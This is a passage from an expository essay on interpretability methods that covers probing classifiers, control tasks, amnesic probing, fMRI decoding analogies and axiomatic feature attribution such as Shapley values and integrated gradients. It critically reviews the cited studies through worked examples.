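A probe can predict parts of speech well without learning anything about how the model processes sentences. "The" is almost always a determiner, and most other words usually have the same tag too. If an activation reveals which word it belongs to, a flexible probe can simply memorise each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For parts of speech, it has four steps:

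1. List every distinct word in the collection of sentences.
2. Give each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones. "Dog" might become a preposition.
3. Relabel the sentences so that each word has its random tag wherever it occurs.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by detecting which word an activation belongs to and recalling its tag. Even a perfect memoriser has to guess for words that were missing from the training data. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

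selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They reported these percentages for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

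The large probe with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra flexibility mainly helped it memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

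The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the non-linear probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often correctly labelled it singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the non-linear probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name. If so, the model itself may never have combined them.

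Results were worse for dependencies, where the real task was to find the word that each word depends on. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler probe had a selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) of 6.6 points but was only 89.0% accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a non-linear probe may sometimes be worth using, because a simple one can miss information about syntax.

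Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes predict both the real and the random tags.

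Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached its score by memorising. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe relied on an arbitrary list of words and tags, but a selective probe can still ignore context. Words with the same part of speech often have similar vectors even before a model takes context into account, which makes the real tags easier to learn than random ones. Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write in their survey that high selectivity indicates the representation genuinely encodes the property.

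*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its proposed method gets the tags by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper ranked it the most selective. A possible explanation is that activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling of words, even a random one, easier to learn.

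Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did, but other data sets need different controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but breaks any other link between labels and activations. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

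A control score is therefore useful only if the control matches a shortcut that the data allow. Although subtracting a control score is a general method, the inference is good because the shortcut does not account for the probe's success in this particular data set.

### Why a layer adds no information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *X* is a sentence, *h(X)* its activations and *Y* a grammatical property, then

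I(Y; h(X)) = H(Y) − H(Y | h(X)),

where *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the property in bits and *H(Y | h(X))* is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Since the model computes the activations from the sentence alone, it can lose information about the property but cannot add any:

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

By the data-processing inequality, a model's activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence they are computed from. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that different sentences always produce different activations, which is plausible because activations can take so many values. If so, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The inequality applies to that recovery too, so the sentence can't contain more information about grammar than the activations, and the two amounts must be equal.

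A probe therefore can't measure how much grammatical information the model has added, because it has added none. The objection also removes the usual reason for preferring simple probes. Any imperfect probe underestimates the mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. A perfect probe would measure how far sentences determine their grammar, which is a fact about language, and the result would be the same for any network that keeps sentences distinct, even an untrained one.

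However, mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Suppose the input is two binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and *Y* is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The digits determine *Y*, so they carry 1 bit of information about it, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four possible inputs correctly. Now suppose a layer computes a number *z* that equals *Y*. This number also carries 1 bit about *Y*, but a linear probe on *z* classifies all four inputs correctly because the layer has made the information easier to extract.

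Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing might measure how easily information can be extracted, and their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. But in six of the eleven languages tested, the estimates of this information were lower for BERT, though only slightly in Telugu. The researchers explain that the probes had limited training data and could not extract all the information in the vectors.

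In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing the word's fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits and knowing its BERT vector reduced it to 0.23, so most of the information came from the word itself. BERT was better than fastText for predicting the type of dependency between two words in every language, but the largest gain was 0.55 bits out of 4.48, in English. Inferring from a probe's score that a model uses context to work out grammar therefore requires knowing how much of the grammar can be predicted from the words alone, which depends on the language and the task.

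Other researchers have tried to measure ease of extraction directly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The score is therefore worse when the probe has to be complicated. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a kind of mutual information that accounts for how much data is available for learning. It proves that this quantity does not obey the data-processing inequality, so the quantity can increase from one layer to the next.

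These measures answer the objection, because they identify something that a layer can contribute. But information that is easy for a probe to extract may not be easy for the rest of the model to extract. Inferring one from the other is justified only if later layers extract information in a similar way to the probe. For linear probes, there are fairly general grounds for thinking that they do, because BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, whose components begin by applying linear maps to the activations, usually after rescaling them. This fact supports the inference for a whole class of networks, much as the uniformity of the elements supports inferences about many melting points. However, it shows only that later layers could easily use what a linear probe finds, not that they do use it.

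### Properties that training did not require

If networks retained only the information their task required, decodability would be good evidence of use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether they do by training networks on a task for which a particular property was useless. Each network received two sentences and had to predict whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. From about 393,000 pairs, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help to distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of the original pairs.

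They then trained probes to predict the tense of other sentences, half of which were in the past tense. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless in the network's training, and 82.9% in the comparison. Results were similar for probes that predicted whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because the words that determined the right answers in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training data.

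Most of the information seems to have come from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers trained this type of network on the full data set starting from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But with random word vectors, it still made little difference whether tense varied in training. The probe's accuracy was 63.1% when tense was constant and 63.8% when it varied.

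In an artificial version of the task, the "sentences" were strings of letters, and the first implied the second if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c*, which had no bearing on the answer, at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* much better than chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller activations, though these networks were just as good at the main task. This suggests that networks with spare capacity tend to retain irrelevant information.

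Ravichander and colleagues used small networks of older types. They showed that a property was unnecessary, which is slightly weaker than showing that a network didn't use it. Information about tense in the original word vectors might still have affected some answers, and an intervention could test whether it did.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. Removing one probe's directions is usually not enough, because a new probe can find the same property along other directions. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

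This can remove hundreds of directions, which might damage BERT's predictions regardless of what the directions contained. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. They also supplied the correct labels for the removed property, retrained the final step of the model, and checked whether word prediction recovered. It recovered for most properties, but not fully for dependency types.

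The table gives results for the last layer when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the word correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Before removal (%) | After random removal (%) | After removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
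| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can decode but BERT does not seem to use. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, which is closer to how BERT was trained, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

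Parts of speech, by contrast, seem to matter to BERT's word predictions. Removing the 12-tag version reduced prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions reduced it by about 4. With the words hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

The evidence about dependency types is much weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. They conclude that dependency types are important for predicting words, but they had to remove 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the words were hidden, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.67%. By the researchers' own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency types.

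They also report that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance (a rank correlation of about 0.09). With only six properties, this is only weak evidence about whether the two are related in general. The phrase boundaries are more informative, because a single clear exception refutes a rule that is supposed to cover every case.

A probe can also mislead about where a model uses a property. When the words were visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early in the process, although they studied a larger version of BERT. When the words were hidden, parts of speech were especially important around layer 3, but probes could extract them accurately only near the last layer.

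Like removing a single direction, this method can damage properties that happen to correlate with the target. It also misses information that a linear probe can't find, and later layers can recover what an earlier layer has lost. With the words visible, removing parts of speech from any of the first seven layers reduced the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. For any given model, layer and property, inferences from removal therefore depend on what else the removal damaged and whether the model kept or rebuilt the property. Later work, such as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), changes the encoded information instead of only deleting it, so researchers can test whether the output changes as predicted.

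As with the number that tracked "wonderful", even a successful intervention may not show what an activation represents. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. The neuron might stand for "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or for "male", in which case its effect on "el" isn't a sign of bias. We can't tell which from the training data, however accurate the probe or large the effect of the intervention. We would need to know how the neuron responds to men who aren't doctors and doctors who aren't men.

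### Decoding brain activity

Neuroscientists use a method much like probing, called multivariate pattern analysis. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity in each. Researchers train a classifier to predict what a person is seeing or doing from the pattern of activity across many voxels, then test it on new scans.

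In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) identify a principle behind this work, which they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Ritchie et al. argue that this is false because decodability is a poor guide to the content of neural representations. They don't reject decoding, but suggest ways to improve the inference.

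The dictum is still common in the field. *Canonical template tracking*, a paper on measuring neural representations, states that above-chance decoding informs us about the content of brain representations. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* uses decoding to evaluate the "coding" of different types of information.

*The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms* (Vilarroya, 2013) lists four assumptions behind studies that decode mental states from brain scans: that the fMRI signal is a marker of neural activity, that the pattern found by the classifier is neurally real, that the features used in the analysis match the way the brain represents the stimulus, and that the pattern is a representation. The first has no counterpart in artificial networks, because researchers can read their activations exactly. But exact measurements don't establish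 that the features used in the analysis match the way the network represents its input, or that the pattern is a representation.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from patterns of activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of these patterns predict how people categorise the object. A pattern that predicts people's choices is a better candidate for something the brain uses, though the pattern and the choices might both depend on activity elsewhere. Researchers have to check this link to behaviour for each brain area and task.

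Interventions on brains can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage the birds recover. The sudden intervention also disturbs other circuits, so its immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Likewise, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

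### From an active region to a mental process

Neuroscientists also make inferences from activity in a brain region to a mental process, which they call reverse inference. For example, a researcher might find that a region often active in studies of fear is active during a new task, and conclude that the participants were afraid. Bayes' theorem shows how strong this evidence is. If *M* is the mental process and *A* is activity in the region,

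P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)].

Suppose the region is active in 60% of studies that involve the process and 20% of studies that don't. If the process was as likely as not to be involved before the researcher saw the scan, then

P(M | A) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

If the initial probability was only 0.1,

P(M | A) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25.

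The second result is easier to see with 100 studies. Ten involve the process, and the region is active in six of them. The region is also active in 18 of the other 90, so the process is present in only six of the 24 studies in which the region is active. The same scan triples the odds in both calculations, but the process is probably present in the first and probably absent in the second.

Two facts could strengthen a weak reverse inference. The first is that the region is rarely active without the process. If it were active in 2% of studies that don't involve the process, instead of 20%, the probability that the process occurred would rise from 0.25 to about 0.77, even with an initial probability of 0.1. Once researchers have established this fact for a region, they can use it in many studies, as long as the new tasks resemble the ones already surveyed. The second is that the task was already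 likely to involve the process. This fact applies only to that task.

Bayes' theorem applies to every region and process, so it is a universal rule of the kind Davey's view allows, with local facts as its inputs.

The same rule applies to probes if *M* stands for "the network uses this property" and *A* for "a probe predicts this property well". A successful probe then supports *M* only if probes succeed more often on properties that networks use than on properties they don't.

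The experiments on grammar give little reason to assume this. Elazar and colleagues' probes did well on all six properties, including the phrase boundaries that made no difference to word prediction at the last layer. Six properties in one model are too few to estimate how often probes succeed when a network uses a property and when it doesn't. But in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, probes for tense scored about 83% whether tense had been useless in training or had varied, so the score should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the network needed tense for its task.

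## Attribution scores derived from axioms

Research on feature attribution suggests that a mathematical proof might provide the global warrant that a probe's accuracy doesn't. Researchers list properties, called axioms, that any reasonable attribution score should have, and try to prove that only one kind of score has them all. Such a proof would apply to every network, so anyone who accepted the axioms could trust the score without checking it in each new case.

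Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they doubted that experiments could settle which attribution method was best. One common experiment alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the network's output falls. But the output may fall only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. They could think of no experiment that would show whether an odd result came from the attribution method, the network or the altered data.

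### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how the players in a cooperative game could divide what they earn together. To apply his solution to a network, researchers treat the *n* features of an input as the players and the output as the earnings. Let *v(S)* be the output when only the features in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

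where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. In words, if the features arrive one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature *i* arrives.

Shapley values satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
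- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

For any given *v*, no other way of dividing the output satisfies all four axioms. But a network doesn't come with a *v*, because it needs a value for every feature, so researchers have to decide what to use in place of the absent ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes three common choices. Researchers can insert a fixed baseline value, average over values drawn from a data set regardless of the present features, or average only over cases that match the present features.

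The two kinds of average can give different scores. Suppose a network outputs *x₁* and doesn't use *x₂*, but in the data both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above average. If researchers draw absent values without regard to the present ones, *x₁* gets ½ and *x₂* gets 0. If they average only over cases that match the present values, each feature gets ¼, because *x₁* is always 1 when *x₂* is 1. Both pairs of scores satisfy Shapley's axioms. The dummy axiom doesn't exclude the second pair, because it applies to *v* rather than to the network, and *x₂* does affect that *v*. A method with a valid uniqueness proof can therefore give a positive score to a feature the network never uses.

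### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. They illustrated its weakness with a network that computes *f(x)* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so a score based on it is also 0, even though *x* alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

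Their solution, called integrated gradients, is to choose a baseline input *x′*, move in a straight line from it to the actual input, and average the gradients along the way. If *F* is the function the network computes, the score of feature *i* is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

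Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and a form of symmetry, where the baseline serves as the input with no features present. They also satisfy implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, however they compute it.

Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims. The first, taken from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, is that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Path methods add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, straight or not. The second claim is that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features equally.

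Neither claim holds quite as stated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restates Friedman's theorem to include averages of several path methods, and notes that these averages can also preserve symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are such an average. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that, according to Lerma and Lucas, some single-path methods other than integrated gradients also satisfy all the axioms.

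The gap is in the proof that the path must be straight. The proof considers an input whose features all equal 1, with a baseline of zeros. Symmetry requires a straight line there, but it doesn't determine the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Suppose a method changes one feature at a time, starting with the one that has to change least, and changes features together if they have to change by the same amount. This method satisfies all the axioms in the 2017 paper. The table compares it with the other two for a network that outputs the smaller of *x₁* and *x₂*. The input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1.

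| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Smallest change first | 0 | 1 |

Researchers can restore uniqueness by adding axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that, among methods that use a single, steadily advancing path, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change the scores. This excludes "smallest change first", because measuring *x₂* in thousands would reverse the order. Excluding Shapley values takes a longer list of axioms, and it isn't obvious that we should exclude them. At (1, 3), only an increase in *x₁* would raise the output further, which favours integrated gradients. But neither feature alone could have raised the output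 from 0, which favours an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

### Two baselines for one input

The choice of baseline matters even when the methods agree. For example, a network that computes *f(x₁, x₂)* = *x₁x₂* outputs 1 on the input (1, 1).

With the baseline (0, 0), the two features rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to each feature equals the value of the other, which averages ½ along the line, so integrated gradients gives ½ to each. The Shapley values are also ½ each, because whichever feature is added second raises the output by 1.

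With the baseline (1, 0), *x₁* doesn't change, so the factor (*x₁* − *x′₁*) makes its score 0. The gradient for *x₂* is 1 everywhere along the line, so its score is 1. Shapley values agree again, because adding *x₂* raises the output by 1 whether it comes before or after *x₁*.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Output at (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
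| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises by 1 in both cases, and both pairs of scores satisfy every axiom. The axioms restrict how a method divides the change from a given baseline, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

To choose one, we need to know what the user is asking. Suppose the network models a lamp that lights when its battery is connected (*x₁*) and its switch is on (*x₂*). If someone asks why the lamp is lit when it was dark a moment ago with the battery connected, the answer is the switch. If they ask why it is lit when it was dark in its box, with no battery and the switch off, the answer is both the battery and the switch. This fits Lipton's view of explanation, because each question contrasts the lit lamp with a different earlier state.

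Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero and the input carries no signal, such as a black image. They note that an image of random noise carries no signal either, so this advice still leaves a choice of baseline. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the actual image gets an attribution score of exactly 0, even if the network recognises pandas by their black patches.

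Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, adapts Shapley values to the user's preferences and beliefs. In one example, two people have identical medical data and both want to lower their predicted risk of diabetes, but one wants to do so without eating less carbohydrate and the other without eating less fat, so Watson calculates their scores against different sets of comparison cases. This seems right if the scores are meant to guide action, though a network and an input then no longer determine a single explanation.

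Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The lamp example is an exception, because the two conflicting pairs of scores satisfy the same axioms, but once the question is clear, only one pair answers it.

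Completeness is useful when the baseline differs from the input in only one feature. That feature's score must then equal *F(x)* − *F(x′)*, the actual effect of the change on the output. This holds for every network, but running the network on *x* and *x′* and subtracting the outputs gives the same number.

### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed from its present value. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear scores can't be used to answer such questions reliably without further information about the network. In the paper, "linear" means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each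 feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about. For the applicant, the range might be incomes within £1,000 of their own, with a baseline of zero income.
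- The networks under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with various simple behaviours outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually are.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and decides by some rule that looks only at the scores. Let *a* be the lowest probability that the rule is right about any network whose output rises, and *b* the lowest probability that it is right about any network whose output falls. The theorem implies that

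a + b ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be *x* = 1 and the baseline *x* = 0, and suppose the user asks about values of *x* between 0.9 and 1.1. One network computes *f(x)* = *x*, and another computes *g(x)* = (11/9)*x* up to *x* = 0.9 and 2 − *x* after that. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives *x* a score of 1 in both. But increasing *x* to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. Linearity extends the argument to networks with more features, because such a network may ignore all but one feature.

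This is a worst-case result, and scores could still be informative about the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for slightly altered inputs. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the experiments tested individual pixels, while people usually look at which regions a heatmap highlights.

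Despite the theorem, users can still infer how the output changes from attribution scores if the network is linear, and from gradients if the changes to the input are small enough. The theorem also doesn't apply if the baseline is inside the range the user is asking about. Users can also skip the scores and query the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if the output never changes faster than the input.

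Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the result when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Integrated gradients and SHAP do satisfy completeness and linearity, but their scores don't justify inferences about the network's behaviour on nearby inputs unless the user knows something more about the network. Bilodeau and colleagues say that users can't tell in advance whether a method will suit their task without strong additional knowledge of the data and the network. This fits Norton's account of induction well. If a network were close to linear over the relevant range, that fact would warrant the inference, but the axioms don't establish it.

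### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often rank the features of the same input differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

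Two methods can conflict without either being wrong, since they may measure different things. But the conflict is a problem for anyone who uses one method to find "the important features", because another reputable method might well have given different ones.

Perhaps we should trust an explanation when different methods agree on it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) develops this idea from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, the result is less likely to come from any one weakness. But the methods may all agree on a wrong explanation, so Schuster and Boge also require that each method first give consistent results across related cases.

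Even this extra requirement may not be enough. In the one-feature example, every complete method gives a score of 1 to both *f* and *g*, so the methods agree. The scores are also stable, changing only slightly when the input does. Yet users can't tell from them whether the output rises or falls. Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number were more convincing because they relied on different physical processes and could go wrong in different ways. Attribution methods that share a baseline and an axiom can miss the same thing, so users have to check how independent the methods are for the particular question they want to answer.

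### Explaining a network after training

Researchers call attribution methods post hoc because they are meant to explain a network after training, without simplifying it. Critics object that these methods produce rationalisations. LIME's linear model, for example, works differently from the network and sometimes makes different predictions.

Some philosophers reply that scientists routinely learn from simplified models. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure. An explanation of a network may likewise leave things out and still be useful. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect copy of the network, but physicists know that the gas law works well at low pressure and badly near the point where a gas turns to liquid. Users of attribution scores also need to know where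 the simplification fails, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that they often don't.

*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) identifies three problems with explanation methods. Most don't report error rates, so nobody can test their explanations severely. Most also produce a single finished explanation, although a good one usually takes several rounds of questions and answers. Finally, users often don't specify whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data.

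To show what purely predictive models miss, Watson describes a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The network rated patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A negative attribution score for asthma would accurately describe the network, but it would be dangerously wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

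Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a general argument from this kind of gap. Scientists often train a model to predict some phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin argue that this isn't justified even when the model is reliable and the explanation is faithful to the model, because neither quality tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. We judge reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Perfect scores on both still wouldn't reveal the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation.

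The size of the gap depends on what "reliable" covers. The pneumonia network was reliable only for patients who received the usual treatment. A model that also correctly predicted outcomes under different treatment would have to capture some of the counterfactual structure. It might still reach its predictions by a quite different mechanism, so Oh and Jin's argument is strongest when the claim is about mechanism.

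Their conclusion allows post hoc methods to suggest hypotheses, if other theory or evidence supports taking them seriously. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) is less cautious, arguing that approximate explanations can yield justified scientific understanding if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) also holds that explanations can help scientists understand the world when they are testable and part of a research process. The three works disagree less than their titles suggest, because they all make the inference depend on evidence from outside the model and the explanation.

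Boge and Mosig also distinguish what a network has learned from how it works. In their example, particle physicists gave networks extra physical quantities, and performance hardly improved. When the physicists instead removed such information from the data, performance collapsed. This was evidence that the networks had learned to extract the information themselves, but it did not show how they stored it.

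### Different internals with the same scores

Attribution scores for inputs, like the deletion score for "not", are limited because networks that work differently inside can get the same scores. Implementation invariance guarantees identical scores whenever the networks compute the same function.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two small networks, though they use it to criticise other methods. Write ReLU(*z*) for the larger of *z* and 0. Both networks have a hidden unit *b* = ReLU(*x₂*), and they differ as follows:

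| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit a | ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(x₁ − 1) |
| Output | ReLU(a − 1 − b) | ReLU(a − b) |
| Value of a when x₁ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give *x₁* a score of 1.5 and *x₂* a score of −0.5 in both networks. But *a* is active in network A whenever *x₁* is positive, and in network B only when *x₁* exceeds 1. Someone who inferred from the scores that the network has a unit that detects positive values of *x₁* would be right about A and wrong about B.

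Methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through the network layer by layer, give A and B different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a fault, because training might arrive at either network by chance. It is a fault in a method meant to show how the output depends on the input. A method for studying internals must be sensitive to the implementation, but a difference in input scores doesn't identify the internal difference behind it. Showing that the scores change when the network's weights are randomised wouldn't identify it either.

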